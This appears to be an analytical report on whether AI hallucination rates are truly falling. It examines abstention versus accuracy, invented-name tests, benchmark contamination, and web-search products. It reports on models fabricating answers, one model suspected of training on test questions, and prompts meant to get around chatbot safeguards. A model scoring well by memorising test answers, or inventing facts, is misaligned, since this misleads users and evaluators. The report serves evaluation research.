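| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.9 | +18.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.9 | +17.1 |

The whole gain comes from the lower conditional rate. (The two separate changes add up to 16.9 instead of 17.1 because the effect of each depends slightly on the other.) On the 6,000 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 39 fewer correct answers and 1,067 fewer wrong ones, and declined or only partly answered 1,106 more.

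The same method explains why the net score stayed flat from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The change in accuracy alone would have added about 13 points, and the change in the conditional rate alone would have subtracted about 15.

This arithmetic doesn't separate knowledge from willingness to answer, because accuracy depends on both. Claude Sonnet 4 declined or only partly answered more than half of the questions, so some of its successor's higher accuracy may come from attempting more of them. The Gemini case is easier to interpret because Gemini 3 Pro answered nearly everything, so its accuracy is close to what it could achieve by guessing whenever it was unsure. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have withheld a few correct answers, so its accuracy may slightly understate what it knew.

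How often Gemini 3.1 Pro declines to answer also seems to depend heavily on the test. On AA-Omniscience, it declined or only partly answered 22% of the questions, which was about half of the questions it didn't get right. On Epoch's bare version of SimpleQA Verified, it declined only 2%, although it probably missed about a quarter. AA-Omniscience's harder, more specialized questions could explain some of this difference, but the advice in its prompt probably does too. A leaderboard that sent only the question might have shown little or no improvement from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

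### Is better declining real progress?

For someone who can't check an answer, "I don't know" is clearly better than a wrong answer. A person who asks about a drug interaction may act on a confident mistake, but will look elsewhere if the model declines to answer. Some questions also have no answer that a model could find, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public. *AbstentionBench* (2025) combines 17 datasets to test whether models decline when they should, and includes math and science problems with necessary information missing. Better knowledge would not help with those problems, and an instruction to guess would rule out the right reply, which is to decline.

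Declining the right questions also takes some ability. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, it answered about 62 more questions per 100, adding about 6 correct answers and 56 wrong ones. Assuming the instruction left its other answers mostly unchanged, the extra answers were right only about 9% of the time, compared with 43% for its answers to the question alone. If the model had declined at random, the two rates would have been similar.

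The case against counting this as progress is that the model has learned no new facts, and a user who needs the answer still doesn't have it. A sentence in the prompt can also remove the improvement, as Epoch's change shows. Developers also seem to raise and lower models' willingness to answer between releases. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* noted that its o1 models declined more often than GPT-4o models, and suggested that reasoning might help them recognize what they don't know. But o3, a later reasoning model, declined almost none of the same questions.

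An outsider can produce much of the improvement without changing the model. Kalai and colleagues asked each of their four models the same question twice, had the model judge whether its two answers agreed, and replaced the answer with "I don't know" if they did not. With the bare question as the prompt, this reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised its net score from 5 to 28. It gave 7 fewer correct answers per 100 questions and about 30 fewer wrong ones, so the existing model could evidently already catch many of its errors.

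Frequent declining also doesn't show that a model is advanced. OpenAI points out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can easily decline a question in that language, while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate its confidence.

Better declining should count as an improvement if the trend is meant to show how often people receive invented facts, but not if it is meant to show how much models know. In the first case, it should count even when a change of prompt could undo it, because Kalai and colleagues are surely right that people rarely state how confident they want a model to be, so most of them get the default behavior. But the improvement should come mainly from withholding wrong answers. A model that also withholds many correct ones has only traded fewer wrong answers for fewer correct ones, and some users will prefer the old balance.

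### Comparing models at the same answer rate

To tell a better model from a more cautious one, we can compare their errors when both answer the same share of questions. This requires a confidence value for every answer, such as the percentages that OpenAI asked models to state in its 2024 SimpleQA tests. A tester can sort the answers from most to least confident, keep the top 20%, and count how many are wrong. Repeating this for the top 40%, 60% and so on gives a curve of errors against answer rate, often called a risk-coverage curve.

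Here is an invented example in which both models answer all 100 questions:

| Answers kept | Wrong, model X | Wrong, model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 20 most confident | 1 (5%) | 3 (15%) |
| 40 most confident | 5 (13%) | 7 (18%) |
| 60 most confident | 14 (23%) | 12 (20%) |
| 80 most confident | 28 (35%) | 19 (24%) |
| All 100 | 46 (46%) | 28 (28%) |

Model Y can answer more questions correctly, but model X is better at picking out its most reliable answers. Y would suit someone who wants most questions answered, and X would suit someone who wants a few answers with very few mistakes. If one model had a lower error rate at every answer rate, it would be better for both users. A normal leaderboard reports each model's error rate at only one answer rate, whichever the leaderboard's prompt happens to produce.

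The percentages don't have to be accurate for this method to work. A model that gives 95% confidence when it is right 60% of the time still produces a useful curve if its stated confidence is lower on the questions it gets wrong. If it gives 95% for every answer, the answers can't be sorted by confidence. Agreement between repeated answers can also measure confidence, without relying on the model's stated percentages.

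Most leaderboards publish no confidence values, but their totals still limit the curve's possible shape. Suppose an older model answers a share *a* of the questions and gets a share *w* of all questions wrong, while a newer, more cautious model answers a smaller share *b*. To match the newer model's answer rate, the older one would have to withhold answers to a share *a* − *b* of the questions. At best, it would withhold wrong answers first, leaving a share *w* − (*a* − *b*) wrong, or none if that is negative. At worst, it would withhold correct answers first, leaving *w* or *b*, whichever is smaller. Withholding at random would leave *w* × *b*/*a* on average.

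| Older model, limited to the newer one's answer rate | Wrong, at best | Wrong, if random | Wrong, at worst | Newer model's actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, compared with GPT-5-mini (SimpleQA) | 16% | 29% | 37% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro (AA-Omniscience) | 22% | 32% | 40% | 22% |

(The o4-mini row uses the bare-question results from Kalai and colleagues. The Gemini row treats partly correct replies as declined, because the published figures do not separate them.)

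The comparison of the small models is inconclusive. If o4-mini withheld enough answers to match GPT-5-mini's answer rate, and 92% of the withheld answers were wrong, the two models would have the same record. That is plausible, since 79% of all o4-mini's answers were wrong and about 91% of the answers GPT-5-mini withheld were wrong. The models may differ mainly in how readily they guess, which would fit their similar accuracy when told to guess.

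If Gemini 3 Pro had matched Gemini 3.1 Pro's result just by cutting back to the same answer rate, about 96% of the answers it withheld would have had to be wrong, although only 42% of all its answers were wrong. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA suggests that this would be difficult. With that check, Gemini 3 Pro withheld about 10 correct answers for every 19 wrong ones, so only about two thirds of the withheld answers were wrong. The check is crude and the questions were different, but Gemini 3.1 Pro probably improved at recognizing its own errors rather than just declining more often.

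The totals are much less informative in the other direction. If a model answers a share *c* of questions correctly and declines a share *d*, its accuracy when forced to guess should lie roughly between *c* and *c* + *d*. On Epoch's bare question, that range was 2 points wide for Gemini 3.1 Pro but 64 points wide for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so only a new run could show how much Claude Sonnet 4.5 knew.

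The two-answer check also happens to bring three of the four large models to similar answer rates, which allows a rough comparison without any confidence values:

| Model | Wrong, question only | Answer rate after check | Correct after check | Wrong after check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | 56% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 51% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 54% | 34% | 20% |

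When the prompt contained only the question, Claude Opus 4.5 gave far fewer wrong answers than the other two models. When all three answered at similar rates, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the most wrong answers, and GPT-5 gave more correct answers than it did. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore gave few wrong answers in the original results because it declined a third of the questions, not because it was better at telling which of its answers were right.

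## Do newer models score better because the tests were published?

Once a test is on the web, its questions and answers can end up in later models' training data, which researchers call contamination. A model that has memorized a test's answers will score higher on it without being more reliable on other questions. On tests that use invented names, contamination can raise or lower a score.

In the invented-name tests from *PhantomBench* and *HalluLens*, the models had finished training before the names were published, so contamination can't have affected the results. Scores on these tests show no general improvement from one model generation to the next.

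### How PhantomBench makes its names

Jung and Gonen started from 17 collections of real names and used one method for terms and another for entities, such as events, places and creative works. To make a new term, their program replaces half the words in a real one. Some replacements are blends of other words. For example, the program merges "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". To make a new entity name, it joins a phrase found in many real names, such as "Battle for", to a rarer word, such as "Wagner".

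The program then searches Dolma v1.7, a collection of web pages, academic papers, books and code, for each new name in four styles of capitalization. It discards any name it finds there, which leaves 62,411 names, made up of 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities. Nearly half of these names are medical terms from a single source.

The filter can let through real names, either because they were coined after Dolma's text ends in 2023 or because Dolma happens to lack them. The invented entities also tend to be vaguer than real ones. When two readers rated a small sample for specificity on a five-point scale, the invented entities averaged 2.6 and rare real ones averaged 3.6. For terms, the ratings showed no clear difference.

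Jung and Gonen asked models four questions about each name: whether it exists, what it means, and what date and place are associated with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the replies, and if a model didn't decline to answer, its reply counted as a fabrication.

### Did newer models invent less?

Six small open models answered questions about the full set of names. On average, they fabricated answers 16.2% of the time when asked whether a name exists and 33.4% of the time when asked what it means. The second question presupposes that there is something to explain, and models often accept the presupposition. Questions about dates and places can contain the same presupposition. When Jung and Gonen asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma 3 placed it in North Tarrytown, New York.

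| Model | Exists? | Meaning | Date | Place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% | 16.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% | 73.3% |

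Gemma 3 alone accounts for much of the overall average. Without it, the rates would be about 10% for existence and 23% for meaning.

The table includes two pairs of successive generations, Gemma 2 and 3 and Qwen 2.5 and 3. The fabrication rate more than quadrupled from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. The Gemma 3 model is larger, with 12 billion parameters to Gemma 2's 9 billion, but size probably doesn't explain the increase, because a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did even worse. It fabricated 90% of the time on a subset of medical terms. On the three collections that subset was drawn from, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 averaged about 65% and Gemma 2 about 15%.

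Qwen's fabrication rate hardly changed between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. The published average rose by 1.2 points, but it gives each of the 17 collections equal weight, whether the collection has 300 names or 28,000. Weighting the collections by their number of names shrinks the rise to about 0.1 points. Qwen 3 fabricated a little less about terms and a little more about entities.

Qwen 3 is also slightly larger than Qwen 2.5 (8 billion parameters compared with 7 billion), and the effect of size is hard to predict. Jung and Gonen tested five sizes of Qwen 3 on smaller subsets of terms and entities. Averaged over both subsets and all four questions, the rate fell from 21% for the smallest model to 7% for the 14-billion-parameter model, then rose to 18% for the 32-billion-parameter model. In the Llama 3 family, the rate was 8% with 8 billion parameters and 22% with 70 billion.

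More capable models weren't reliably better either. On the same subsets, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 23% and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which graded its own replies, averaged 28%. The reasoning models did worse. A version of DeepSeek R1 averaged 47%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b averaged 49% at its low reasoning setting. At the medium setting, gpt-oss-20b's average fell to 36%, but that figure includes only the replies it finished. It finished just a quarter of its replies to questions about the places associated with terms, so the improvement may come partly from leaving out the unfinished replies.

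Bang and colleagues provide a comparison between generations in which size doesn't differ. In one part of their invented-name test, they mix the words in real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines to make names such as "Penapis lusitanica". In the other, three language models make up businesses, events and products, including a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and a web search removes any name that turns out to be real. Llama 3.1 70B treated the invented names as real 24.0% of the time, and its successor Llama 3.3 70B did so 40.8% of the time. The rate rose on both parts, from 41% to 67% on the mixed names and from 7% to 15% on the others. (Llama 3.1 70B was also the grader. It agreed with human judges about 95% of the time, so grading errors are unlikely to explain a rise this large.)

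Results from the two tests can't be combined into one trend, because the same model can have very different rates on them. Qwen 2.5 7B fabricated 9% of the time on PhantomBench and 49% on the test by Bang and colleagues. Gemma 2 9B's rates were 17% and 40%, so which model did better also depends on the test. Neither test includes a model newer than 2025, so these results don't show whether the leading models of 2026 still invent details this often.

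Even when a model declines to answer a question, its reply can include false or invented claims about related things. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which a model had declined and found such claims in 11 of them.

### What happens when an invented name becomes public

Publishing a list of invented names can spoil it as a test in two ways. A later model may be trained on the list, or on an article about it, and learn that the names are fake. It will then decline questions about them without having become any better at spotting other names it doesn't know. But if the names appear in text that treats them as real, a later model may repeat the false information and score worse.

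Models can even learn opposite things from the same document. Jung and Gonen's paper describes "Methods in Intelligent Human" as nonexistent, but it also prints a reply in which Gemma 3 answers a question about it instead of declining. A model trained on the whole paper would probably learn that the name is fake, but one trained on a copy of the reply without the rest of the paper might learn that it is real.

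The best-documented case of an invented name passing for real is "bixonimania", a skin condition around the eyes supposedly caused by looking at screens. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made it up, and in 2024 her team posted two fake studies of it on a preprint server, where researchers share papers before peer review. She also mentioned it in blogs. She told Feltman in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the studies contained obvious clues. The papers stated that the whole study was made up and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their lab.

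Chatbots started using the name anyway, and Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* names ChatGPT and Gemini. According to Osmanovic Thunström, when she described red eyelids, chatbots first suggested ordinary causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. A peer-reviewed article then cited one of the fake papers and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, which gave later models a more respectable source for it.

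This case shows that an invented name can spread, but not how it reached the chatbots. They may have learned it in training or found the preprints by searching the web while answering. Only the first would be contamination. If they learned it in training, Bang and colleagues wouldn't count their replies as hallucinations, because the replies match the training data. But the replies were still false and would have misled a person with sore eyes just as much.

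Testing models on bixonimania, an invented disease, may now overstate how well they recognize fake diseases. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the two preprints about it are no longer online. Articles such as Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* now describe the condition as an invention. A model trained on those articles could easily answer correctly about bixonimania and still accept another fake disease as real.

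### Comparing published names with fresh ones

PhantomBench and the test by Bang and colleagues can guard against this problem because their programs can produce new names at any time. But a new list alone doesn't show whether an earlier improvement was real, because the new names may be easier or harder than the old ones. A tester can find out by giving both lists to an older model, trained before the first list came out, and to a newer one.

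Here is an invented example with 1,000 names in each list:

| Fabrication rate | Published names | Fresh names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 38% | 42% | 4 points |
| Newer model | 15% | 31% | 16 points |
| Improvement | 23 points | 11 points | 12 points |

The older model can't have seen either list, so its score is 4 points lower on the fresh names either because they are slightly harder or by chance. The newer model scores 16 points lower on them. The extra 12 points are the estimated effect of publication, while the newer model's 11-point improvement on fresh names seems real. With independent samples of this size, the margin of error for the 12 points is about 6 points, so this comparison could easily miss a smaller effect. Comparing the two models name by name would reduce the margin.

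If the newer model had been trained on text that treated the published names as real, its gap would shrink or reverse. For example, if it fabricated 35% of the time on the published names and 31% on the fresh ones, publication would have made it look 8 points worse than it was. The two effects can also cancel out when a model has learned to treat some names as fake and others as real, so a tester should look at individual names as well as the averages.

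The fresh names have to be as plausible as the published ones, and the readers' ratings that Jung and Gonen collected are a reasonable way to check this. Using the same program for both lists helps, but a model trained on thousands of PhantomBench names might learn their style as well as the names themselves. It would then also decline questions about fresh names from that program, and the comparison would show no leak. Adding fresh names made by a different method, such as the businesses and products invented for Bang and colleagues, would help catch this.

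### Why the test also needs rare real names

Among the models Bang and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 8B is an extreme case of one that fabricates less by often declining to answer. It treated only 13% of invented names as real, one of the lowest rates in the test, but it also declined 83% of a separate set of questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. On PhantomBench, the models with this tendency were Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.

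Real names can also change the interpretation of a trend. In the comparison between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, the newer model appears simply to have become worse. Bang and colleagues' Wikipedia questions give a fuller account:

| | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names treated as real | 24% | 41% |
| Real questions declined | 52% | 20% |
| Real questions answered correctly | 30% | 40% |
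| Real questions answered wrongly | 18% | 40% |

The newer model answered much more often, whether or not the thing it was asked about existed. Per 100 questions about real things, it got 10 more right and 22 more wrong. Most users would probably prefer the older model's balance, but a test made only of invented names would not have shown the extra correct answers.

The real names should be rare, because a model can tell famous names from invented ones by familiarity alone, while a rare name is nearly as unfamiliar as an invented one. Jung and Gonen compared names that occur at least 500 times in Dolma with names that occur at most 15 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented names had a correlation of 0.76 with the rate for rare real names and 0.32 with the rate for common ones. Jung and Gonen conclude that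 invented names can stand in for rare real names in tests. The correlation also means that a model that does well on invented names may be withholding answers about real things that few people write about, such as an uncommon disease.

Counting how often a model declines on real names isn't enough. A model that never learned about a rare disease should decline, and some questions about real things have no good answer, such as the exact date when a general term first appeared. Jung and Gonen found that on common names, models often accepted that the thing existed but avoided the specific question. A better control would ask questions with known answers about rare things and grade the replies as correct, wrong or declined. A model would then have to decline on invented names and still answer correctly about the real ones it knows.

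### Leaked questions and answers

Contamination is harder to define for ordinary questions, because a factual test is supposed to measure what a model learned in training. If a copy of SimpleQA in the training data teaches a model that Michio Sugeno received the 2010 Rosenblatt Award, the model does know that fact and can answer a user's question about it correctly. But the test's questions are meant to represent a much larger number of obscure facts, and a model that has memorized the test may be no better on the rest.

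Newer models probably do score better on older tests because the tests were published. Bang and colleagues describe TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, as saturated because it has become part of models' training data.

Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct trained on the questions in SimpleQA Verified, the test by Haas and colleagues. This doesn't mean that other high-scoring models also trained on the answers, or that Qwen3-Max-Instruct's scores on other tests are unreliable. But the suspicion is a good reason to leave the model out of any trend line based on SimpleQA Verified.

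The Decoder reported on a study that tested Qwen2.5, an earlier model family from the developer of Qwen3-Max-Instruct, on newly generated math problems. The study concluded that the Qwen2.5 models relied heavily on memorized data. This shows how new questions can expose memorization that a published test would miss, but it isn't evidence about Qwen3-Max-Instruct, which is a different model on a different kind of test.

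We can work out how large a leak would have to be to explain the rise in scores on SimpleQA Verified as a whole. Suppose a model would know a share *a* of the answers without any leak and has memorized a share *m* of the rest from a copy of the test. Its accuracy is then *a* + *m*(1 − *a*). Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 72% right in December 2025, and the best score in Epoch's run in late 2026 was 94%. For a model with Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge to reach 94% through leaks alone, *m* would have to be 22/28, or 79%. A few web pages that quote sample questions could not leak that many answers. A complete copy of the test in the training data might, and every question is public, so the scores alone can't rule out a leak that large.

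A fresh set of similar questions would be a better check, and it doesn't have to make scores unstable. Bang and colleagues generate a fresh set of 5,000 Wikipedia questions for their short-answer test. Over three runs, the standard deviation of a model's results averaged only about 1 point.

AA-Omniscience, the test that deducts a point for each wrong answer, provides the best evidence against a widespread leak. Most of its questions are private, and when version 1.1 launched in October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions. The correlation was 0.991, and on average the models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions. If many models had memorized the public answers, they should have scored higher on those questions.

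Both figures are necessary. If every model had gained 10 points on the public questions, the correlation would still be nearly perfect, but the average difference would be 10 points. If some models had made large gains and others had lost points, the average difference could still be near zero, but the correlation would be lower. Together, the two figures make it very unlikely that many models have a large advantage on the public questions, provided that the public and private questions were equally hard to begin with.

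These figures are much weaker evidence about any single model. If one of the 86 models gained 20 points from leaked answers and the others gained nothing, the average difference would rise by only 0.23 points. The correlation might hardly change either. If the models' net scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, then even with a correlation of 0.991, models would typically fall about 3 points from the trend line, and one or two could fall much further from it. So even if Qwen3-Max-Instruct is among the 86, we can't use this result to confirm or dismiss Epoch's suspicion, which concerns a different test anyway. To find a contaminated model, we would need each model's public and private scores.

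The comparison also depends on when the public questions came out. Artificial Analysis dropped the 600 published questions from version 1 when it made version 1.1. If the public set in the comparison is newly released, no model could have trained on the published copies by launch, and the close match would show only that the two sets are equally hard. The match would still be a useful baseline, because a gap in later models would point to a leak. The comparison would not detect a leak that affected both sets, for example if a developer kept the private questions that testers sent to its models and trained on them.

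The older version of the test allows a firmer conclusion, because only a tenth of its 6,000 questions were public. Accuracy among Anthropic's leading models rose from 36% for Claude 4.1 Opus in November 2025 to 67% for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. If a model that knew as much as Claude 4.1 Opus had also memorized the answers to all 600 public questions, it would have scored 100% on those and 36% on the rest, or about 42% overall. Memorization of the public questions can therefore explain at most about 6 points of the 31-point rise.

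## Do results for raw models hold for products with web search?

SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience and the invented-name tests measure raw models, which answer from memory. Most people use products such as the ChatGPT and Gemini apps, which can search the web before answering. Search removes most errors on short factual questions. On harder questions it helps some models far more than others, enough to reverse their order, so a ranking of raw models is a poor guide to how the products built on them rank.

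### What a product adds

Besides web search, a product has instructions from its developer, called a system prompt, that users don't see. It may also pick a different model or reasoning setting for each question. The developer can change any of this without renaming the product.

The reasoning setting alone can change a model's hallucination rate a lot. In *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of long answers with citations, GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions was 46% with reasoning off, 29% at the low setting, 34% at medium and 26% at high, so more reasoning didn't always help. OpenAI runs GPT-5.5 Instant at low reasoning effort for its users, according to its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), so a score from a higher setting wouldn't describe what they get.

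Unannounced product updates can make a repeated test misleading. In August 2026, the US public radio network NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, published a test of chatbots and search engines using 30 questions based on false claims spread by China, Iran and Russia. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Microsoft's Bing no longer produces an AI summary for the questions it failed that NPR had sent to Microsoft, and Google said that some of its answers had already changed. Repeating the 30 questions now would show an improvement that might not extend to other questions.

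Outside testers often use the API, because a program can send hundreds of questions through it. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes an audit of seven chatbots by Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a US nonprofit. In October 2026, Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about one in three questions about how to vote. Anthropic objected that part of the research used the API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the website and found similar results. This comparison was internal, but sending the same questions by both routes is the right way to check whether using the API changes the results.

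The same product can give different answers on different days. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the British fact-checking organization Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots correctly answered 2025 on some days and wrongly answered 2022 on others, so an audit on a single day would record only one of the two answers.

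### Finding and reading instead of remembering

A model with search only has to find a page that contains the answer and read it correctly, whereas a raw model must have learned the answer in training. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 Thinking scored 95.1% on SimpleQA with search. Without search, the model scored 50.9% on SimpleQA Verified. The score with search is close to SimpleQA's practical ceiling of about 97%, so the test can hardly measure further progress among models with search.

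Web search prevents some errors of recall, but models can misread what they find. Full Fact asked chatbots how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. On one day, Gemini took the total of 14,526 arrivals up to 1 August and subtracted the 2,316 for July. It subtracted correctly, but its answer of 12,210 still included the arrivals on 1 August. Models can also use outdated figures. According to TRT Haber, Gemini and Claude in some answers gave asylum seekers' weekly allowance as £8.86, although the rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

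FACTS Search, part of the same suite as FACTS Parametric and FACTS Grounding, tests how well models find and combine information. One question asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, identified only by their nationalities and fights. Google DeepMind gives every model the same search tool, so no model benefits from a better search engine. Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on this test, compared with 35% fewer on FACTS Parametric, which allows no search. For these two models, the raw results understated the relative improvement with search. But the Gemini app has its own search system and instructions, so FACTS Search doesn't measure the product itself.

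Live search also creates a problem similar to training contamination. If a test's answers are on the web, a model can look them up during the test, even if its training ended before anyone wrote the questions. Google DeepMind has published 890 of the FACTS Search questions and keeps 994 private, and the combined score covers both sets. A model that found the public answers would get an inflated average, but the gap between its public and private scores would show this. SimpleQA has no private set, so a high score with search may come partly from pages that reproduce the test.

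### Long answers with citations

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard partly because short questions had become too easy for models with search. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines (250 each) and coding (200). After each of the tested model's first two replies, a second language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question, so each conversation contains three replies. The prompts tell the tested model to cite a source for its factual claims.

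An automatic judge based on GPT-5-mini takes up to five claims from each reply, searches for the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, which Wei and colleagues deliberately left out. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used only 100 opening questions in each field except coding, which gives at most 1,500 claims per field. For coding, a whole reply counts as hallucinated if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist, and the rate is calculated over 600 replies.

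These rates count a true claim with a bad citation as a hallucination, so they don't measure the share of statements that are false. The judge is fairly reliable. On a sample of more than 120 claims, it agreed with two human readers 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, and the readers agreed with each other 93% of the time. However, all of those claims came from the research questions.

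| Field | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking's average hallucination rate is 6 points lower than Claude Opus 4.5's without search but 8 points higher with it. On coding, Opus 4.5 has the lower rate without search and GPT-5.2 Thinking has the lower rate with it, because search halves GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate and doesn't improve Opus 4.5's. Search made no detectable difference to Opus 4.5 on coding, where its rate rose 3 points with a margin of error of about 5, or to GPT-5.2 Thinking on legal cases, where its rate rose 2 points with a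 margin of at least 3.

Search is much better at preventing invented sources than at making models report real ones correctly. On the research questions, search cut the share of claims with a reference failure from 39% to 7% for Opus 4.5 and from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. But 52% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims and 30% of Opus 4.5's were still not supported by their sources. Fan and colleagues suggest that the kind of source explains the difference between the models. GPT more often retrieved research papers, many of which are PDFs that the models couldn't open, while Claude cited far more encyclopedic pages. If so, Opus 4.5's lead comes partly from choosing sources that are easier to read, which helps someone who wants a correct summary more than someone who needs the original research.

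Fan and colleagues used the default search in each company's API, so even the models with search were not full products. They left out Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned.

HalluHard also lets readers compare model generations with the same search access. Without search, the average hallucination rate fell from 64.8% for GPT-5 Thinking to 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, with a drop of at least 9 points in every field. With reasoning switched off, it fell from 71.8% to 58.8%. The follow-up questions depend on each model's earlier replies, so the conversations aren't identical, but a drop this consistent is probably real. Comparing GPT-5 Thinking without search to GPT-5.2 Thinking with search would show a fall of 26.6 points, but only 11 of those points come from the newer model and the other 15.6 come from search.

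Tests with a single question also miss how hallucination rates change over a conversation. In the three fields with citations, the rates rose, and between 3% and 20% of the bad references in a first reply reappeared later. In coding, the rates fell because the questions usually became narrower.

### NewsGuard's false claims

NewsGuard has repeatedly tested popular chatbots on false claims in the news. Its yearly comparison used 10 claims in each test, with three prompts per claim. Euronews (2025) describes the prompts as a neutral question, a leading one that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious one meant to get around safeguards. With 10 chatbots, that makes 300 replies. Each reply repeats the claim, debunks it or is a non-response.

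NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported these results:

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Non-response | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated it, as a share of replies that took a position | 26% | 35% |

(The last two rows are calculated from the first two.) Chatbots repeated more false claims but also debunked more. NewsGuard (2025) announced in a press release that the "average fail rate" had doubled. Under NewsGuard's own broader definition, which also counts non-responses as failures, the rate had fallen from 49% to 35%.

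NewsGuard blames a trade-off in which chatbots gained live web search and stopped declining to answer, but then relied on unreliable sites, including some that Russian disinformation networks had set up. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) also cites both changes. Because they happened over the same period, the averages can't separate their effects.

Fewer refusals would explain roughly half of the 17-point rise. If the chatbots had answered the 31% of prompts they used to decline, and had repeated the false claim at the old rate of 26%, the overall figure would have risen by 8 points. The other 9 points could have arisen because the declined prompts were harder, answers had become worse, or search had led chatbots to bad sources.

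Perplexity is the clearest evidence that fewer refusals don't explain the whole rise. The Decoder reports that Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024 and repeated 46.67% a year later. It had no refusals in 2024 and already used web search, so neither a drop in refusals nor the addition of search explains its increase. Perplexity alone accounts for nearly 5 points of the 17-point rise in the ten-chatbot average, but its result is based on only 30 replies. Gemini's increase from 7% to 17% is a change from 2 replies in 30 to 5, which could easily be chance. Claude stayed at 10%.

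A more basic problem is that NewsGuard changes the claims between editions. In May 2025, *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (NewsGuard, 2025) focused on claims from a single Russian network. The June report (NewsGuard, 2025) drew on that month's news, including the Israel-Iran war. *AI False Claim Monitor* (NewsGuard, 2025) gives the results for July, and *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (NewsGuard, 2026) has a figure for January 2026.

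| Edition | Chatbots | False claims | Non-responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% |
| June 2025 | 11 | 28% | 12% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20% | 5% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% |
| January 2026 | 11 | more than 28% | – |

The rate of false claims rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as in the whole year. If NewsGuard had compared August 2024 with July 2025, it would have reported a rise of 2 points. NewsGuard tested eleven chatbots in July and ten in August, but that can't explain the jump. Even if the eleventh chatbot had repeated no false claims in July, the other ten would have averaged only 22%. ChatGPT switched to GPT-5 in August, but it was one of ten chatbots and repeated false claims 40% of the time that month, so it can account for at most 4 of the 15 points.

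The choice of claims is therefore the most likely cause of much of the month-to-month change, and probably of some of the yearly rise. The 300 replies cover only ten claims, so a single claim that most chatbots get wrong can move the average by several points. To isolate the effect of search, NewsGuard would need to test the same chatbots on the same claims with search on and off. NewsGuard also supplies data for safeguards in AI models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need such safeguards.

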